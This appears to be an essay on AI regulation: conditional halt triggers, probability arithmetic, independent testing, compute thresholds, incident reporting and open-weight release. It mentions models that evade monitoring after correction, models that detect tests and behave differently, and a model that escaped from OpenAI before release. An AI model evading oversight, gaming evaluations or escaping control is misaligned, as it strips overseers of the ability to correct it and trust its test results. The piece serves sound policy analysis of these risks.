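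Two people who disagree about the future can both accept such a rule. For someone who thinks there is only a 2% chance that AI will ever reach the level that triggers a $500 billion halt, the commitment has an expected cost of $10 billion. A worried expert who thinks AI will reach that level gets the halt if it does.

Regulators still need to estimate the probability of catastrophe under a trigger, but the estimate is now conditional on a model having the specified capability. If a sceptic initially puts the risk at 0.1%, the trigger must be about six times as likely to occur if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, in order to raise the estimate to the 0.625% that the illustrative halt needs. Someone who starts at 0.01% needs a trigger that is about 63 times as likely.

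An ability that most harmless models will also have is weak evidence of danger. If four-fifths of safe futures include a model that is expert at hacking, such a model is at most 1.25 times as likely to appear in a dangerous future. A sceptic who put the chance of a dangerous future at 0.1% would then raise it to no more than about 0.125% when one appeared. A better trigger for a halt would combine ability with evidence about control, such as a highly capable model that keeps evading monitoring after its developer has tried to correct the behaviour. Ability alone can still justify safeguards against misuse, because a person who wants to do harm could use an otherwise harmless model.

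One weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company can rewrite them. The July FRONTIER text would have required a large developer to follow its own published framework, but would have let the developer change it if it published a justification within 30 days.

### Amodei's proposal

Two days before the government restricted the models of his company, Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed having outside experts test advanced models and creating a power to block them. Under his proposal, the "then" of an if-then commitment would become an order based on a test of the model in question. In its order to Anthropic, the government used a power to block without any published test.

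In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks Congress for the same combination of binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. It also claims that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts make plain that AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are good evidence for compulsory testing, and the letter's demands can be justified without the claim about catastrophic and existential risks.

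The main dispute is over who should test. Private testers need customers, so a developer may shop around for a lenient one. Government testers don't depend on fees, but they answer to an administration that a federal judge found had illegally retaliated against an AI company. Publishing the test and its pass mark in advance would limit both problems. A company could then also ask a court to check whether the tester had followed the procedure, which a judge could do without knowing anything about machine learning.

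### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

A trigger protects people only if someone can tell when a model has passed it. Laws often use computing power as a first filter because officials can measure it, but it is only a proxy for ability, and researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. The July FRONTIER text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and let the regulator raise that figure but not lower it. As a result, a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently could have stayed permanently below the threshold.

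Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Suppose a model produces a working attack once in every 200 attempts. Evaluators who try 100 times have a 61% chance of seeing no working attack, while a criminal who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly get one. A model can also gain abilities after testing, when users connect it to better tools. Regulators can respond by setting the trigger well below the level of ability they fear and by repeating the tests, though this produces more false positives.

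A test just before release can also come too late, as it would have for the model that escaped from OpenAI in July, which the company had not yet released. The SAFE AI Act addresses this with tests before internal use.

### Tests that mislead

Many of the tests that these laws would rely on do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, points out that the framework's most important requirements depend on methods nobody has developed. Officials who have to decide before those methods exist may treat whatever test is available as if it measured the danger.

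A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that refuses to help a tester build a weapon may therefore still help a user outside the test, whereas a model that does help has shown that it can. A regulator could reasonably restrict a model for failing, while treating a pass as only one part of the case for its safety.

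Incidents are a useful check on tests because they occur in real use. The July FRONTIER text counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it hurt no one, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the text's four kinds of incident required no harm. Deception by a model did not count if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because a company that had to report every such result as an incident would have a reason to stop looking for deception. But it also means some of the clearest early evidence would reach officials only through other reports.

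As triggers, though, incidents suit only harms that start small, such as intrusions and thefts.

### Large firms and open models

Approval takes a larger share of a small company's budget. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of a $10 billion development budget but 10% of a $100 million one. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomed that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". The companies may be sincerely worried, but they would also gain if the rules kept competitors out. The same suspicion applies to Amodei's proposal. It is a reason to examine the design of the tests closely, but it isn't evidence that the danger isn't real.

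The independent assessments in the July FRONTIER text applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds protect start-ups, and they are reasonable while only the richest companies can build the most capable models. Once a company below the thresholds can build such a model, the assessments would not cover it.

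Open release is harder to fit into any of these systems. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so a strict kill-switch requirement would forbid open release of every model it covered. The July FRONTIER text was milder and treated publishing the weights as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment. A regulator could then let developers publish models whose abilities add little to what people can already download, and refuse only those that would make dangerous new abilities available. It could also reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety before open release than before a company offers the same model on its own servers.
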